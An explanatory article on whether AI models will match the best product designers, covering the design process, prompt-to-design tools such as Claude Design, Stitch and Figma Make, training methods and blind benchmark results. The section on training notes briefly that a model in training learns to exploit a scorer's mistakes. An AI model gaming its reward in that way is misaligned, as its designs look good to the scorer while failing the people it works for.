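# Whether AI will match the best product designers, and what designers would then do

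## What product designers do and what is claimed about AI

Product designers decide how a product works, looks and behaves for the people who use it. In software firms, they usually design apps and websites. Industrial designers do the same job for physical products such as kettles and wheelchairs. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the code for an app screen from a short written request, and companies sell prompt-to-design tools that do this for people who cannot program. Some people who build these models, and some who study design, expect the models to become as good as the best product designers, though they are nearly always talking about software. Many of them conclude that human designers will then direct the work instead of doing it by hand.

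Designers distinguish between a product's user interface (UI) and its user experience (UX). The UI is the screens and controls people use to operate software, while the UX is how well using the product goes for them, including whether it meets their need at all. A booking form can have an attractive UI but a bad UX if it requires a reference number that patients never receive.

### One appointment app from start to finish

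Suppose a clinic has too many missed appointments, and its director asks for a booking app. The team has a few engineers, a product designer, and a product manager, who decides what the team builds and in what order.

The designer begins with user research. She sits in the waiting room, listens in on calls at the reception desk and interviews a dozen patients. She finds that booking is easy enough but cancelling is hard, because the line is busy and patients give up, then miss their appointments. Many designers condense findings like these into a persona, an invented typical user with a name and a photo, and a journey map, which charts each step that user goes through and where it goes wrong.

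The next step is to frame the problem. The director asked for a way to book appointments, but the interviews suggest that the problem is cancelling them. So the designer and the product manager write a brief, a statement of what the design must achieve, for whom and within what limits. They might require that a patient with poor eyesight and an old phone be able to cancel or move an appointment in under a minute, without calling, and that the app work with the clinic's existing calendar.

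Now she sketches, trying to come up with many ideas before she favors one. They include a text message with a link, a full calendar, and a single large button for "I can't come". She turns the two most promising into wireframes, bare line drawings of screens, and then into a prototype, a clickable version that people can try before the engineers build anything. Five patients try it. Three press "Cancel" because they think it will close the window, and lose their appointments. She changes the label and tests again.

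Much of the remaining work is crafting, which means making the design itself, with its layout, type, colour, interaction and detail. The designer decides what the screen shows when no other slot is free and how large the button should be for someone with a tremor. If the clinic belongs to a hospital group, she may be able to take the date picker from the group's design system, a shared set of interface components and rules for using them. In the handoff, she gives the engineers the finished screens with notes on how everything behaves, and they build the app.

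The usual diagram of this sequence is the double diamond, which the British Design Council popularised in 2005. In each diamond, the designer widens the options and then narrows them. In the first, she widens her view of the problem (the waiting room, the phone calls) and then narrows it to one statement (patients can't cancel). In the second, she widens the range of solutions (the message, the calendar, the button) and then narrows it to one that works in tests. The four phases are called discover, define, develop and deliver. The main lesson is that designers should settle what the problem is, at the point where the diamonds meet, before they draw solutions. If the designer had skipped the first diamond, the clinic would have got a good app for booking appointments when the problem was cancelling them.

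Throughout this work, the designer also chooses which complaint matters, which sketch to drop and which label is clearer. These choices require design judgement, which is the ability to tell better designs from worse ones and say why. People in the trade often call it taste, and much of the argument about AI is about who will have it.

### Two claims that travel together

The prediction about AI is that models will match top product designers and that humans will therefore steer rather than craft. Steering means setting the goal and limits, choosing among results, criticising them and deciding what ships, while a model makes the designs.

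Designers' move from crafting to steering may not depend on AI matching the best of them. A company might give the crafting to a model that is only adequate, because it is fast and cheap, and designers would then be steering long before any model matched the best of them. But if models matched the best designers at everything, including choosing and criticising, skill alone would give no reason to keep a human in charge. Anyone who predicts that people will steer needs to explain which parts of the work will stay human, and why.

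"Match" is also vague. In *Crafting the last mile of delight*, White (2026) interviewed Joel Lewenstein, head of product design at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Lewenstein divides design into deciding what to build and why, laying out the user flows and basic components, and perfecting the small details. He said that the middle step "is now gone" because his team prompts Claude to do it, but that his designers are still better than the models at the details, though this may not last. Between Claude and an outstanding designer, he said, "the designer still wins most of the time".

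So by August 2026 a model had, at one company, taken over work that firms used to hire designers to do, but it was not yet as good as the best designers. A headline about AI "matching designers" could mean that it does such work or that it equals the best. Lewenstein also specified that the designer in his comparison had "enough time", so the result might differ if the designer had an afternoon instead of a month.

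The amount of work also matters. Producing one good cancellation screen is a much smaller task than taking the clinic's request, discovering that it was the wrong request, and turning the right one into a working app.

The common way to judge designs is a blind pairwise vote, in which a judge picks the better of two designs without knowing who or what made them. Some benchmarks include a human-made design for the same brief, called a human reference, so that the vote compares models with people as well as with each other. An Elo rating turns many such votes into one score per contestant, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. In the usual version, a contestant who is *d* points ahead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a designer who beat a model in three contests out of four would be rated about 190 points above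 it.

Votes by designers mostly measure how a design looks to a trained eye. A test with users would measure how many patients manage to cancel, and how quickly. A business would look at sales or, in the clinic's case, missed appointments. These measures can give different results. For example, designers may vote for an elegant, sparse screen on which older patients can't find the cancel button.

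### The dispute over the design process

The best-known criticism of the standard design process came from Jenny Wen, a design lead at Anthropic and formerly a director of design at Figma, which makes widely used interface design software. In her keynote *The design process is dead*, given at the Hatch Conference in Berlin in September 2025, Wen described the routine of research, personas, journey maps, problem statements and wireframes, and called "bullshit" on it. She argued that a product manager with AI tools can now reach a working prototype before a designer has finished writing the problem statement. She also argued that layoffs have left smaller teams whose members each cover more ground, and that projects differ too much in their constraints and unknowns for one sequence of steps to suit them all.

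Part of her complaint is older than AI. The best work she had seen often started from a solution. Her main example is Claude's Artifacts feature, a panel beside the chat that runs the code Claude has just written. A researcher built a rough version, a designer loved it, and the team recognised the need only after seeing it. She also described how her former team spent years after the 2021 launch of FigJam, Figma's shared whiteboard, adjusting colours, selection borders and the way objects snap into line. This work has no obvious place in the double diamond. She picked these successes herself, so they show that good products can come about this way, but not how often skipping the research ends badly.

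In *Don't "Trust the Process"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave an economic reason for taking her seriously. He wrote that building in the wrong direction used to waste months of development time. If it now wastes a few days, a team can risk more wrong directions. He admitted that he has always been a compulsive prototyper and was inclined to agree with her anyway.

Others think the stages still matter. Forrester's *What AI Really Means For Design* defends them as the foundation of effective decision-making. The principles of grounding decisions in evidence and moving from problem to solution have lasted more than half a century, and the research firm expects them to continue. Nielsen Norman Group, a UX research and training company, took a position in between. According to thehuman2ai, the group argues that starting from a solution can work for familiar problems with well-established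 patterns, but that skipping discovery is a liability in new, high-stakes or regulated areas, such as medical software. The clinic's designers could therefore start from a solution for the app's routine settings page, but would need discovery for the rules that give a cancelled slot to another patient.

Wen's own practice is less radical than her slogan. In *The design process is dead. Here's what's replacing it*, a podcast interview published on 1 March 2026, Wen (2026) said that her team still runs user studies and makes mock-ups. She said she also still uses Figma to explore eight or ten versions of an idea, because coding tools tend to pull her down a single path. By her rough estimate, mock-ups and prototypes took 60 to 70% of her time a few years ago, and mock-ups now take 30 to 40%. Working directly with engineers takes about the same share, and she spends some of the rest writing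 code for the product herself. Writing code is crafting, so even at Anthropic designers do more than steer.

### What stays human

In Berlin, Wen hypothesized that once AI let everybody make things, a designer's value would lie in the "ability to choose and curate". She said that a single prompt already produces a passable app, and that designers have to do better than that to be worth hiring. She also said that AI could not generate intuition, by which she meant quick judgement built on long study of users.

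Six months later Wen was less sure of that. Asked whether AI would become very good at taste and judgement, she said that it would get better, and that designers "might be holding onto that a little bit too much". She now saw a narrower role for people, which was to settle disagreements between colleagues about what belongs in a product and to be accountable for the decision, just as an engineer remains accountable for code that Claude wrote. She acknowledged that even this might one day change.

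Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist who co-founded Nielsen Norman Group and has since left it, goes further. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, an essay of 21 May 2026, he predicted that people will soon stop doing UI design and user research themselves and will shape intent instead. He means more by this than writing prompts, since a prompt is only a first rough attempt to express what somebody wants. The full intent includes unstated trade-offs, the risks a user will tolerate, the standard of success and the failures that would be unacceptable. For the clinic, it would include knowing that losing a patient's appointment by mistake is far worse than making her tap twice.

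The same essay separates taste from what Nielsen calls opinion. Taste is the ability to pick the best of several alternatives, and he expects AI to do that well because much of it is matching patterns against earlier work. Opinion is a view about what deserves the user's time, and he assigns it to humans. He warns of many adequate screens, each defensible alone, that do not form a coherent product. Nielsen says these ideas crystallised at a workshop with the UX chiefs of most major AI labs. The workshop's rules prohibited quoting anyone by name, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the chiefs agreed with him.

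A month later, in *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) put a date on the forecast. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything better than the most talented human, around 2030. He used to think that people would keep agency, judgement and persuasion. He now expects judgement to pass to AI by 2030, because AI will know more about what works and makes money. He still thinks people will keep agency, or deciding what AI should do, because evolution gave them drives and machines did not evolve, and persuasion, because colleagues respond to a living person in the room. He offers no data for either claim.

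Nielsen Norman Group disagrees with its co-founder about what AI will come to understand. The firm published its *State of UX 2026*, written by Kate Moran, Raluca Budiu, Sarah Gibbons and other experts there, in January 2026. *Will AI Replace UX Designers?*, by Qt, which sells software for building interfaces, paraphrases the report as saying that designers who merely assemble components from a design system are already replaceable, but that taste, critical thinking, careful judgement and an understanding of context that comes from research are "not easy to automate". thehuman2ai's *Nielsen Norman Group* (2026) gives a stronger summary, saying that contextual understanding of users *cannot* be automated and that AI will still need human direction and verification even as it takes over more tasks. This second claim would need a stronger argument because it covers every future model, whereas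 the first describes only the present difficulty, which better models could overcome.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Killing User Experience?* takes a position close to Nielsen Norman Group's. It argues that a convincing prototype is no evidence that the product solves a real problem or that anyone will use it, so people who can judge this become more valuable as prototypes get cheaper to make. Jakob Nielsen accepts that AI does not yet know what a suggested step means in a particular company or culture, but he expects it to analyze such things better than humans within a few years.

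The reasons for keeping a human in charge therefore concern either ability or authority. Nielsen Norman Group argues that people understand users better than models do. Tests can provide evidence on this, and the argument would fail if models caught up. Wen's point about accountability and Nielsen's about agency concern who has the authority to decide, which no benchmark measures, so they would hold even if models became better designers than any living person. Anthropic and Nielsen Norman Group also have commercial interests in the debate, since Anthropic sells the models and Nielsen Norman Group sells training in the skills it considers safe.

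### What the prediction assumes

For models to match top product designers, and for human designers to end up steering them, the following would have to hold:

- Models can craft whole products, and not only single screens, as well as the best designers, in the eyes of blind judges and in the hands of users.
- Their designs can be distinctive, so that a company using a model does not end up with the same app as its competitors.
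- Some part of judging designs, understanding users or deciding what to build stays with people, either because models do it worse or because someone has to answer for the result.
- A person who no longer crafts can still judge and direct the crafting well.
- Steering saves time even after counting the hours spent on writing briefs, reviewing results and repairing them.
- Companies give the steering to designers, and not to the product managers and engineers who can prompt a model too.
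- Employers go on paying for that work, and beginners still have some way of learning to do it.

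## How AI models produce a design

A language model produces text, so it designs a screen by writing code. Most of this code is in languages that every web browser can read. HTML lists what is on the page and in what order, CSS sets how each item looks and where it sits, and SVG describes drawings as shapes with coordinates. For the clinic's cancellation screen, the HTML would include a button labeled "I can't come", and the CSS would include a line such as `font-size: 20px`. The browser draws the screen from this code, and a short script determines what happens when a patient taps the button.

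### Why models design in code

Claude Design, Anthropic's prompt-to-design tool, began as a side project. In the fall of 2025 Nate Parrott was the only product designer on a team whose engineers had begun to ship features faster than he could design them. He gave Claude screenshots and text from the product and asked it to design a new feature. The results were poor, as Parrott recalls in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* (2026). After about a month of trying other approaches, he asked for HTML and put the live page beside the chat, which worked much better. He then wrote Anthropic's fonts, colours and design principles into the prompt so the pages would match the company's brand.

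His colleagues started using the tool to make clickable prototypes. In older design software, a designer has to draw every state of every screen and link them by hand, but Claude could write a working page. At an offsite meeting of Anthropic Labs, which develops the company's experimental products, everyone made their pitch slides with the tool, often while waiting for their turn to speak. Anthropic Labs then assigned staff to it, and Anthropic launched it in April 2026.

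Parrott attributes the breakthrough to Claude being "really good with HTML". Much of that skill probably comes from training data, since every public web page gives a model HTML to learn from.

Code also has advantages over the alternatives. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts interface generators into three families, which produce pixels, structured layout data or source code. An image generator, which belongs to the first family, could produce a convincing cancellation screen, but the button wouldn't work. To change the button's label, the designer would have to edit the image or generate a new one, and the image wouldn't specify how the layout should change on a narrower phone. Layout data is easier to edit because it lists the elements and how they nest, but it needs other software to run. With code, the designer can change one line without touching the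 rest, and an engineer may be able to build on the same file.

But code is a poor medium for photographs and freehand drawing. Claude Design has no image model, and Parrott advises people to bring an existing logo instead of asking the tool to make one. Image generators can still supply pictures for a page that a language model has laid out. Figma gave outside AI agents access to image and video models for this kind of work in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Figma Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements.

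### From the request to a finished screen

Most tools turn a free-form request directly into one polished screen, but some ask questions first. For *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Valiukas recorded the traffic between his browser and Anthropic's servers while the April 2026 version of Claude Design built a website for an invented surf-retreat business. Anthropic's standing instructions, which ran to 30,240 characters, required the model to ask at least ten questions before writing any code, to state its fonts, palette and layout in advance, and to offer at least three variations. Valiukas's account covers a single session.

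The user can add screenshots, reference images, brand files or a design system to the request, and the tool includes them in the model's input. For the clinic, this material might include the hospital group's date picker and a rule that no text be smaller than 18 pixels. Without such material, the model reuses the same few styles, which is one reason model designs look alike.

The model then writes the files. In Valiukas's session, it called a tool that opened the page in a preview and returned any browser errors. The model fixed the errors and called the tool again. When no errors remained, the software started a second copy of Claude to take screenshots, inspect the page's structure and report problems. The second copy reported that a photo had failed to load, and the first copy replaced the link to it.

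The screenshot matters because valid code can produce a page that looks wrong. A browser reports no error when a label covers a button, but a model that accepts images can find the overlap in a screenshot and change the code that caused it.

After these automatic checks, the user asks for changes. Parrott suggests asking for ten options, though most will be bad, and then for new versions that combine the best parts of two. He makes the final adjustments to size and alignment by hand because this is quicker than describing them and uses no tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure how much someone uses their models.

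Revision is harder for people who don't design for a living. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people interfaces that Claude had generated and asked what they would change. They suggested 332 changes, but many participants said they would not normally have asked for them. One said that shadows and rounded edges made the interface look finished, so it did not occur to him that he could change it. He also feared that a request about one part would alter everything. Another had once asked a model to add something to an interface and got back a rebuilt one. Claude Design lets users click on an element and comment on it, which at least makes clear which part they mean.

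Chen and colleagues tested whether a different order of work would help by having 24 product managers and UX designers from one software company use two tools. Google's Stitch went straight from a written prompt to polished screens. With MindSpan, a research prototype, participants entered the user, goal and tasks in a form, then saw several possible directions, and only then got rough screens. Seeing several directions first challenged participants' assumptions more and showed them possibilities they would have missed. The form helped them think but made starting harder. They still rated polished screens as better suited to their stage of work and to communicating ideas. That gives toolmakers a reason to keep producing polished screens early, even though polish discourages people from asking for changes.

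### What the main tools take in and give back

The best-known tools all accept a written request. They differ mainly in which other inputs they accept and in how close the result is to a working product.

Figma's tools start from the designs and components that a team already keeps in Figma. A feature called code layers, in open beta since October 2026, makes a working prototype from a drawn screen, a captured website, a code repository or a prompt. The Decoder reported that users can extract editable design layers from the code, adjust them and convert them to code again. Figma Make, the company's prompt-to-design tool, can import a product's existing code. VentureBeat reported in May that the tool sends edits back as pull requests, proposed changes that engineers review before accepting. Since October, Figma Make has also been able to set up a database, user logins and hosting for a new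 app.

Claude Design reads design systems from a code repository or design files, and imports Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents. Anthropic's *Claude Design* says the tool checks its output against the design system and corrects it before the user sees it. The user can export a PDF, a PowerPoint file or HTML, or pass the design to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Parrott recommends Claude Code for software that a company will ship, and Claude Design for exploring ideas and getting agreement on them. By December 2026 Claude Design worked inside any conversation with Claude, and Anthropic planned to close the separate website on 14 December.

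Google's Stitch has changed the most. Google's launch post, *From idea to app*, describes a tool that turned a prompt or an image into front-end code and a screen design that users could paste into Figma. Google's *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch* describes the March 2026 redesign, which added a canvas that accepts images, text and code, and a file format, DESIGN.md, for moving a team's design rules between tools. By October, Stitch could produce clickable prototypes and export to both Figma and programming tools, according to Fraga's *Google Stitch 2.0 transforma ideias em interfaces com IA* (2026). In November, Google opened a waitlist for Stitch Loop, an experiment that starts from a product already in use. DesignEng Index's *Week of Nov 16 to 22, 2026* (2026) reports that it takes in logs and user feedback, writes fixes and opens pull requests that a person must approve.

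v0 and Lovable aim at a running product from the outset. v0 belongs to the web-hosting company Vercel. It imports Figma files and design systems, and Vercel's *Introducing the new v0* presents it as a way to ship production apps and websites. Lovable likewise builds and publishes whole apps, and in November it added several more payment services that those apps can use. It asks questions too, but since that month it has kept building while it waits for the answers. It picks an option for itself and reworks the result if the user chooses differently, though it still waits before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data.

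The clinic's designer could therefore use Claude Design to show the director three ways of cancelling an appointment. If the designer asked Lovable for the same thing, she could get an app that patients could open that afternoon, even if no one had checked that it was safe.

### How training can improve the look of a design

A model learns to write working HTML from existing web pages, but many of them are ugly. To make the model's designs look better, a lab needs a way to score them, so that training can make high-scoring designs more likely.

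One way for a lab to improve a model's designs is to show designers pairs of screens the model has made and have them vote for the better one in each pair. The lab then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these votes. The reward model gives each design a score that works like an Elo rating. The first model then generates many designs, the reward model scores them, and the lab adjusts the first model towards the designs that score well. A few thousand human votes can therefore guide training on millions of designs.

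Researchers have also built models that score designs directly from screenshots. To make UIClip (2024), Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP on interface screenshots to assess design quality. A lab could use such a model's scores as a reward.

Rubrics are a third option. The lab breaks a brief into yes-or-no questions, another model answers them for each design, and the share of yes answers becomes the reward. For the clinic, the questions might include whether a patient can move an appointment as well as cancel it, and whether the screen asks for confirmation first. Rubrics catch missing features well but are less useful for judging elegance, which is hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions.

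Each of these methods is only as good as its scorer, because a model in training will learn to exploit any mistake the scorer makes. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Design Creativity Bench* when they compared ways to measure how similar two designs were. Language-model judges agreed with human reviewers more than any other method. But when the team altered designs by increasing amounts, the best judge's scores did not move steadily in one direction, so the team chose a more consistent method that used UIClip and a general image model from Google. The team was building a benchmark, but if a judge with such erratic scores were used in training, it could reward a model for making its designs worse.

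AI companies publish little about which of these methods they use for design. Parrott told Fast Company that his team had been "continuously hill-climbing" Claude's ability to follow design systems, which means improving it in repeated small steps. Those improvements could come from better instructions as well as from training. Investors expect demand for this kind of training. Heavybit's *DevToolsDigest* reports that the startup Taste Labs raised $18.5 million in seed funding to help makers of large models improve their models' taste.

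Instructions can improve a model's designs a good deal without any change to the model. Valiukas found that Claude Design ran on Claude Opus 4.7, the same model Anthropic sold to programmers, and he credits much of the quality of its designs to a long set of standing instructions. These banned gradient backgrounds, several overused fonts and any SVG drawing more complicated than a simple shape. Anthropic probably would not have needed these bans if training had already removed the habits.

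### Where the process breaks

AI models can miss visual mistakes in a design when nobody sends them a screenshot of it. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Karo Zieminski (2026), who builds AI products, gave Anthropic's newest model seven graphic and motion briefs on its release day, 9 November, without a design tool. On a poster, the model placed every small label exactly on a column edge, as she had asked, and moved the large headline six pixels to the left of the edge so that the curve of its first letter would look aligned with the text above. On a logo sheet, however, it put a label behind the thick stroke of the logo, where it couldn't be read. The label's coordinates were valid, and the mistake appeared only once a browser had drawn the page. Zieminski found that sending back one screenshot fixed most errors of this kind.

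Animation is harder to check because the model reviews still images. Zieminski recommends giving it a strip of frames from the animation. A strip shows where a bouncing ball is in each frame, but it would not show a stutter between two frames, and the model has to infer whether the bounce feels heavy or light.

Pictures are another weak point. Claude Design's April version inserted 17 links to stock photos into the surf-retreat site. Valiukas found no sign that it had searched for them, and it appeared to have written the addresses from memory. Sixteen of the links worked, but the automatic check missed the broken one, which was on the gallery page.

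A screenshot check misses other errors because the screen looks fine. Rusia and colleagues, who work at the software company Kombai, had fifteen models produce 160 screens each and checked every screen against a list of requirements from its brief. Every model met more than 93% of the requirements on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, met 99.2%. Human-made designs for the same briefs met 98.0%. Of the models' failures, 33% were missing controls for a workflow named in the brief, and 26% were sample data with counts or totals that did not match. On the clinic's screen, the heading might read "12 appointments" above a list of nine. The model writes both the heading and the list as text, so they may not match unless the page includes a script that counts the rows.

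A design may also not match the explanation that comes with it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Imteyaz and colleagues of five tools, in which more than a quarter of the tools' design reasons did not match anything in the interface. For example, the clinic might get a small cancel button along with an explanation that the design makes cancelling easy for patients with tremors. The designer has to check the screen, because the explanation is not evidence of what the screen contains.

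Even a prototype that passes all these checks may be unfit for release. McSaveney (2026), in *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask*, points out that nobody has checked a prototype from Figma's code layers for accessibility or for speed on a slow rural connection, or secured a server for it. For a clinic that holds patients' records, this work could take longer than the design.

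### What one design costs

Rusia and colleagues also recorded the median cost and time per screen. The table lists eight of their fifteen models, from most to least expensive.

| Model | Cost per design | Minutes per design | Requirements met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5.33 | 13.9 | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.56 | 13.8 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.56 | 13.1 | 99.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.59 | 18.8 | 97.8% |
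| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.12 | 0.9 | 97.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $0.08 | 1.1 | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.02 | 2.5 | 93.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.02 | 10.0 | 96.1% |

Claude Fable 5.1 cost about 43 times as much per screen as Gemini 3.8 Flash and met one percentage point more of the requirements. The requirements covered content and function, so a dull screen could meet all of them, and the small gap does not show that the cheaper screen was nearly as good. The cheapest models were not always quick; GLM-5.3-Flash took ten minutes to produce a screen that cost two cents.

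Much of the expense probably comes from reasoning. Rusia and colleagues ran nearly every model at its highest effort setting, which makes the model write long working notes before it answers. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million tokens of output, so $5.33 would buy about 107,000 tokens, far more than the HTML for one screen normally needs. Its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $40 per million. A designer who wants ten rough options could get them from a cheap model for about a dollar, then use the expensive one for the version she plans to keep.

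These figures cover only the model's work on a single screen. They exclude the time people spend writing the brief, comparing options and repairing the result, which can easily cost more than the model. A randomised trial of Figma Make, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), tested whether the tool saved users any time.

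## How model designs fare against professionals in blind tests

Rusia and colleagues found that the best models now meet a brief's stated requirements about as reliably as human designers do. Researchers usually compare design quality by blind pairwise votes. In one such test, published in November 2026, professional designers rated human work about as good as the best public model's and well below that of one undisclosed AI system.

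### From votes to ratings

Benchmarks often turn thousands of votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every contestant a strength and assumes that

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A contestant three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes in four. To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess, compares each contestant's wins with the number the guess predicts, and adjusts the strengths until they stop changing.

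If judges prefer design A to design B in three votes out of four, and B to C in three out of four, strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly. These strengths also predict that A would beat C nine times in ten, even if no judge has compared the two. A benchmark can therefore rank many contestants without collecting many votes on every pair.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, put the strengths on a more convenient scale. DesignArena's *Methodology* gives the conversion as 400 × log₁₀(strength). Replacing strengths with ratings turns the Bradley–Terry formula into the Elo formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the lead in rating points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1,700 on one leaderboard may be worse than 1,400 on another.

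The model also assumes that one number can describe each contestant. A designer who is excellent at restaurant sites but poor at banking apps gets a rating in between, and its exact value depends on how many briefs of each kind the benchmark happens to include.

### The Frontier Design Benchmark

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) compares AI designs with a human-made design, which it calls a "golden", for each of 33 briefs. The briefs came from real clients on Contra, a marketplace for hiring freelance designers and other creative professionals. Contra Labs, the marketplace's research arm, built the benchmark with a partner called BenchFlow. Sixty-eight professional designers from Contra's network cast 4,311 blind votes.

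The table gives the results for all 17 contestants. The last column applies the Elo formula to the ratings.

| Contestant | Elo rating | Votes won | 95% interval | Chance that the human design beats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gestalt (undisclosed) | 1931 | 90% | 86–92% | 25% |
| Human reference | 1739 | 74% | 71–78% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% | 69–76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% | 69–76% | 57% |
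| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1668 | 70% | 66–74% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1667 | 69% | 65–73% | 60% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1663 | 71% | 66–74% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1638 | 66% | 61–70% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1434 | 39% | 35–44% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 1415 | 40% | 35–44% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 Prime | 1403 | 41% | 37–45% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1366 | 36% | 32–40% | 90% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1335 | 31% | 27–35% | 91% |
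| Muse Wonder | 1249 | 22% | 18–25% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1247 | 23% | 19–26% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1221 | 20% | 17–24% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 12% | 9–15% | 97% |

The human designs won 74% of their votes, but several of their opponents were weak. They are rated 26 points above Claude Fable 5.2. Under the formula, that lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.065)), or about 54%, so professionals would pick the model's design almost half the time. Gestalt is rated 192 points above the human designs and should beat them in about 75% of votes.

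The formula seems to describe these votes well. It gives the human designs an average predicted chance of 75% against all 16 opponents, and they won 74% of the votes.

The 26-point rating gap between the human designs and Fable 5.2's is too small to show which are better. The interval for the share of votes won is 71% to 78% for the human designs and 69% to 76% for Fable's, so the two mostly overlap. The intervals for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also overlap with the human one. With 136 possible pairs of contestants, judges compared the human designs with Fable's only about 32 times if Contra Labs spread the votes evenly. A 54% result in 32 votes could easily be chance, and the rating gap depends heavily on how each did against the other contestants.

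The uncertainty in the ratings is probably larger than the published intervals. If the votes were spread evenly, each contestant received about 500, and the intervals are about as wide as 500 independent votes would produce. But the human entry has only 33 designs, with about 15 votes each. If a few of those designs were unusually good or bad, more votes on the same designs would not correct for that. A new set of briefs could move the human rating by more than the gap between it and Fable 5.2.

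The models differ from each other far more than the best of them differ from people. Qwen3.8 Max, the next model after GPT-6 Astra, is rated 204 points lower, and the human designs should beat it and every model below it at least 85% of the time. A company that picks a model for its price or its skill at other work could easily get designs that professionals would reject nine times in ten.

Contra Labs also scored the designs on a rubric with 35 dimensions, and reports a correlation of 0.94 between the rubric scores and the designers' ratings of the models. A rubric could achieve a correlation that high mainly by separating strong models from weak ones, so the result doesn't show that rubric scores can distinguish Fable 5.2 from a good professional, or predict which of two designs a judge will choose.

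### The undisclosed system in first place

Contra Labs marks Gestalt as "stealth" on the leaderboard and names no maker. It could be a new model, or an existing one with long instructions and repeated checks of its own screenshots, as in Claude Design. It could even be a service in which people touch up the results. These possibilities would mean different things for the prediction that AI will match designers. Other researchers also can't repeat the test until they know what to run.

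Gestalt's maker may also have trained it on judgements from the same network of designers that later rated it. Contra Labs' *Creative Human Data* advertises professional creatives' judgements to AI companies that want to fine-tune their models. If Gestalt was trained on them, designers outside Contra's network might prefer it by a smaller margin. Contra Labs could settle the question by saying who made Gestalt and what it was trained on.

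A specialised system could plausibly beat the general models at design. On 4 December 2026 MagicPath, which makes design software, released Juice-1, a 27-billion-parameter model that produces finished web pages, including the photographs. MagicPath reports that 92% of Juice-1's pages were free of "slop", the generic look people associate with AI, against 67% for the next best model. The test used 23 prompts, 14 of them for websites, and compared Juice-1 with models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

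However, MagicPath chose the prompts and built the model that judged the pages. The company says this judge agrees with expert designers 82% of the time on which pages are great and which are weak. JP Caparas, who tested Juice-1 for Sulat News in *MagicPath's Juice-1 design taste model, hands-on* (2026), could not rerun the test because MagicPath does not offer the judge to outsiders, so he tried three briefs of his own. On the first run, Juice-1 did not follow an instruction to show "four more pieces" in a shop and left checkerboard backgrounds on two product photos. When he repeated two of the briefs, including the shop, those mistakes were gone.

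Contra Labs' result is much stronger evidence than MagicPath's because its votes came from people. Both tests may still understate what a designer could get from a model by running it several times. Contra Labs' gallery typically lists 14 or 15 AI outputs per brief, so each of the 16 AI systems seems to have entered at most one design for each. Caparas put the cost of Juice-1 at about $0.90 a design, so a designer could generate ten versions for about $9 and keep the best.

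### Whether the human designs stand for the best designers

The human reference shows how good the AI designs are only if we know how good the human designers were. On the leaderboard, Contra Labs calls the goldens the bar for the models, but does not say who made them, how long the work took or how it selected them. The human rating is higher than a typical freelancer's would be if Contra Labs chose the best of several designs for each brief, and too low if it paid for quick designs to complete the benchmark. The goldens might also be the designs clients accepted, in which case some may include a client's bad idea that the designer opposed.

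A well-paid marketplace professional may not be a top designer. Suppose a top designer would beat the human reference in three votes out of four. Her rating would then be about 1930, level with Gestalt, and she would beat Claude Fable 5.2 about 78% of the time. Nobody has measured the gap between top designers and Contra's freelancers, but the example shows that the benchmark is compatible with Joel Lewenstein's remark that an outstanding designer with enough time still beats Claude most of the time.

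Some of the human designers may already meet that standard, but a single rating for the whole group can't show this. If different people made the 33 goldens, the human rating of 1739 is a kind of average across those designers. Separate results for each designer would show whether the best ones beat Gestalt.

The kind of work matters too. The gallery consists largely of websites. A company's public website has to make a good impression quickly, and a judge comparing two pages can assess that. But much of a product designer's work is on apps that people use repeatedly. A judge looking at a picture of the clinic's first prototype probably wouldn't notice that patients would misread its "Cancel" button.

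Contra's commercial interests could bias the results either way. The company runs a marketplace for human designers, so it benefits from showing that their work is worth paying for. It also sells their judgements to AI companies, so it benefits if those companies see design as a skill that they can measure and improve with its help. Contra tells the professionals who vote in its evaluations that their input helps train models. These interests don't mean that Contra Labs altered the results, but an independent group should repeat the test.

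To find out whether AI has matched the best product designers, an independent group would need to recruit designers whom their peers consider outstanding, and ask several of them to answer each brief. The group should give them enough time and money to do their best work, and report how much of each they had. The briefs should include whole apps with error messages, empty screens and an existing design system. Designers and models should have the same photographs and customer research, because judges may otherwise vote on the pictures. After the blind votes, the group should give working versions to users and measure how many complete their tasks.

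### What professionals vote on when every design works

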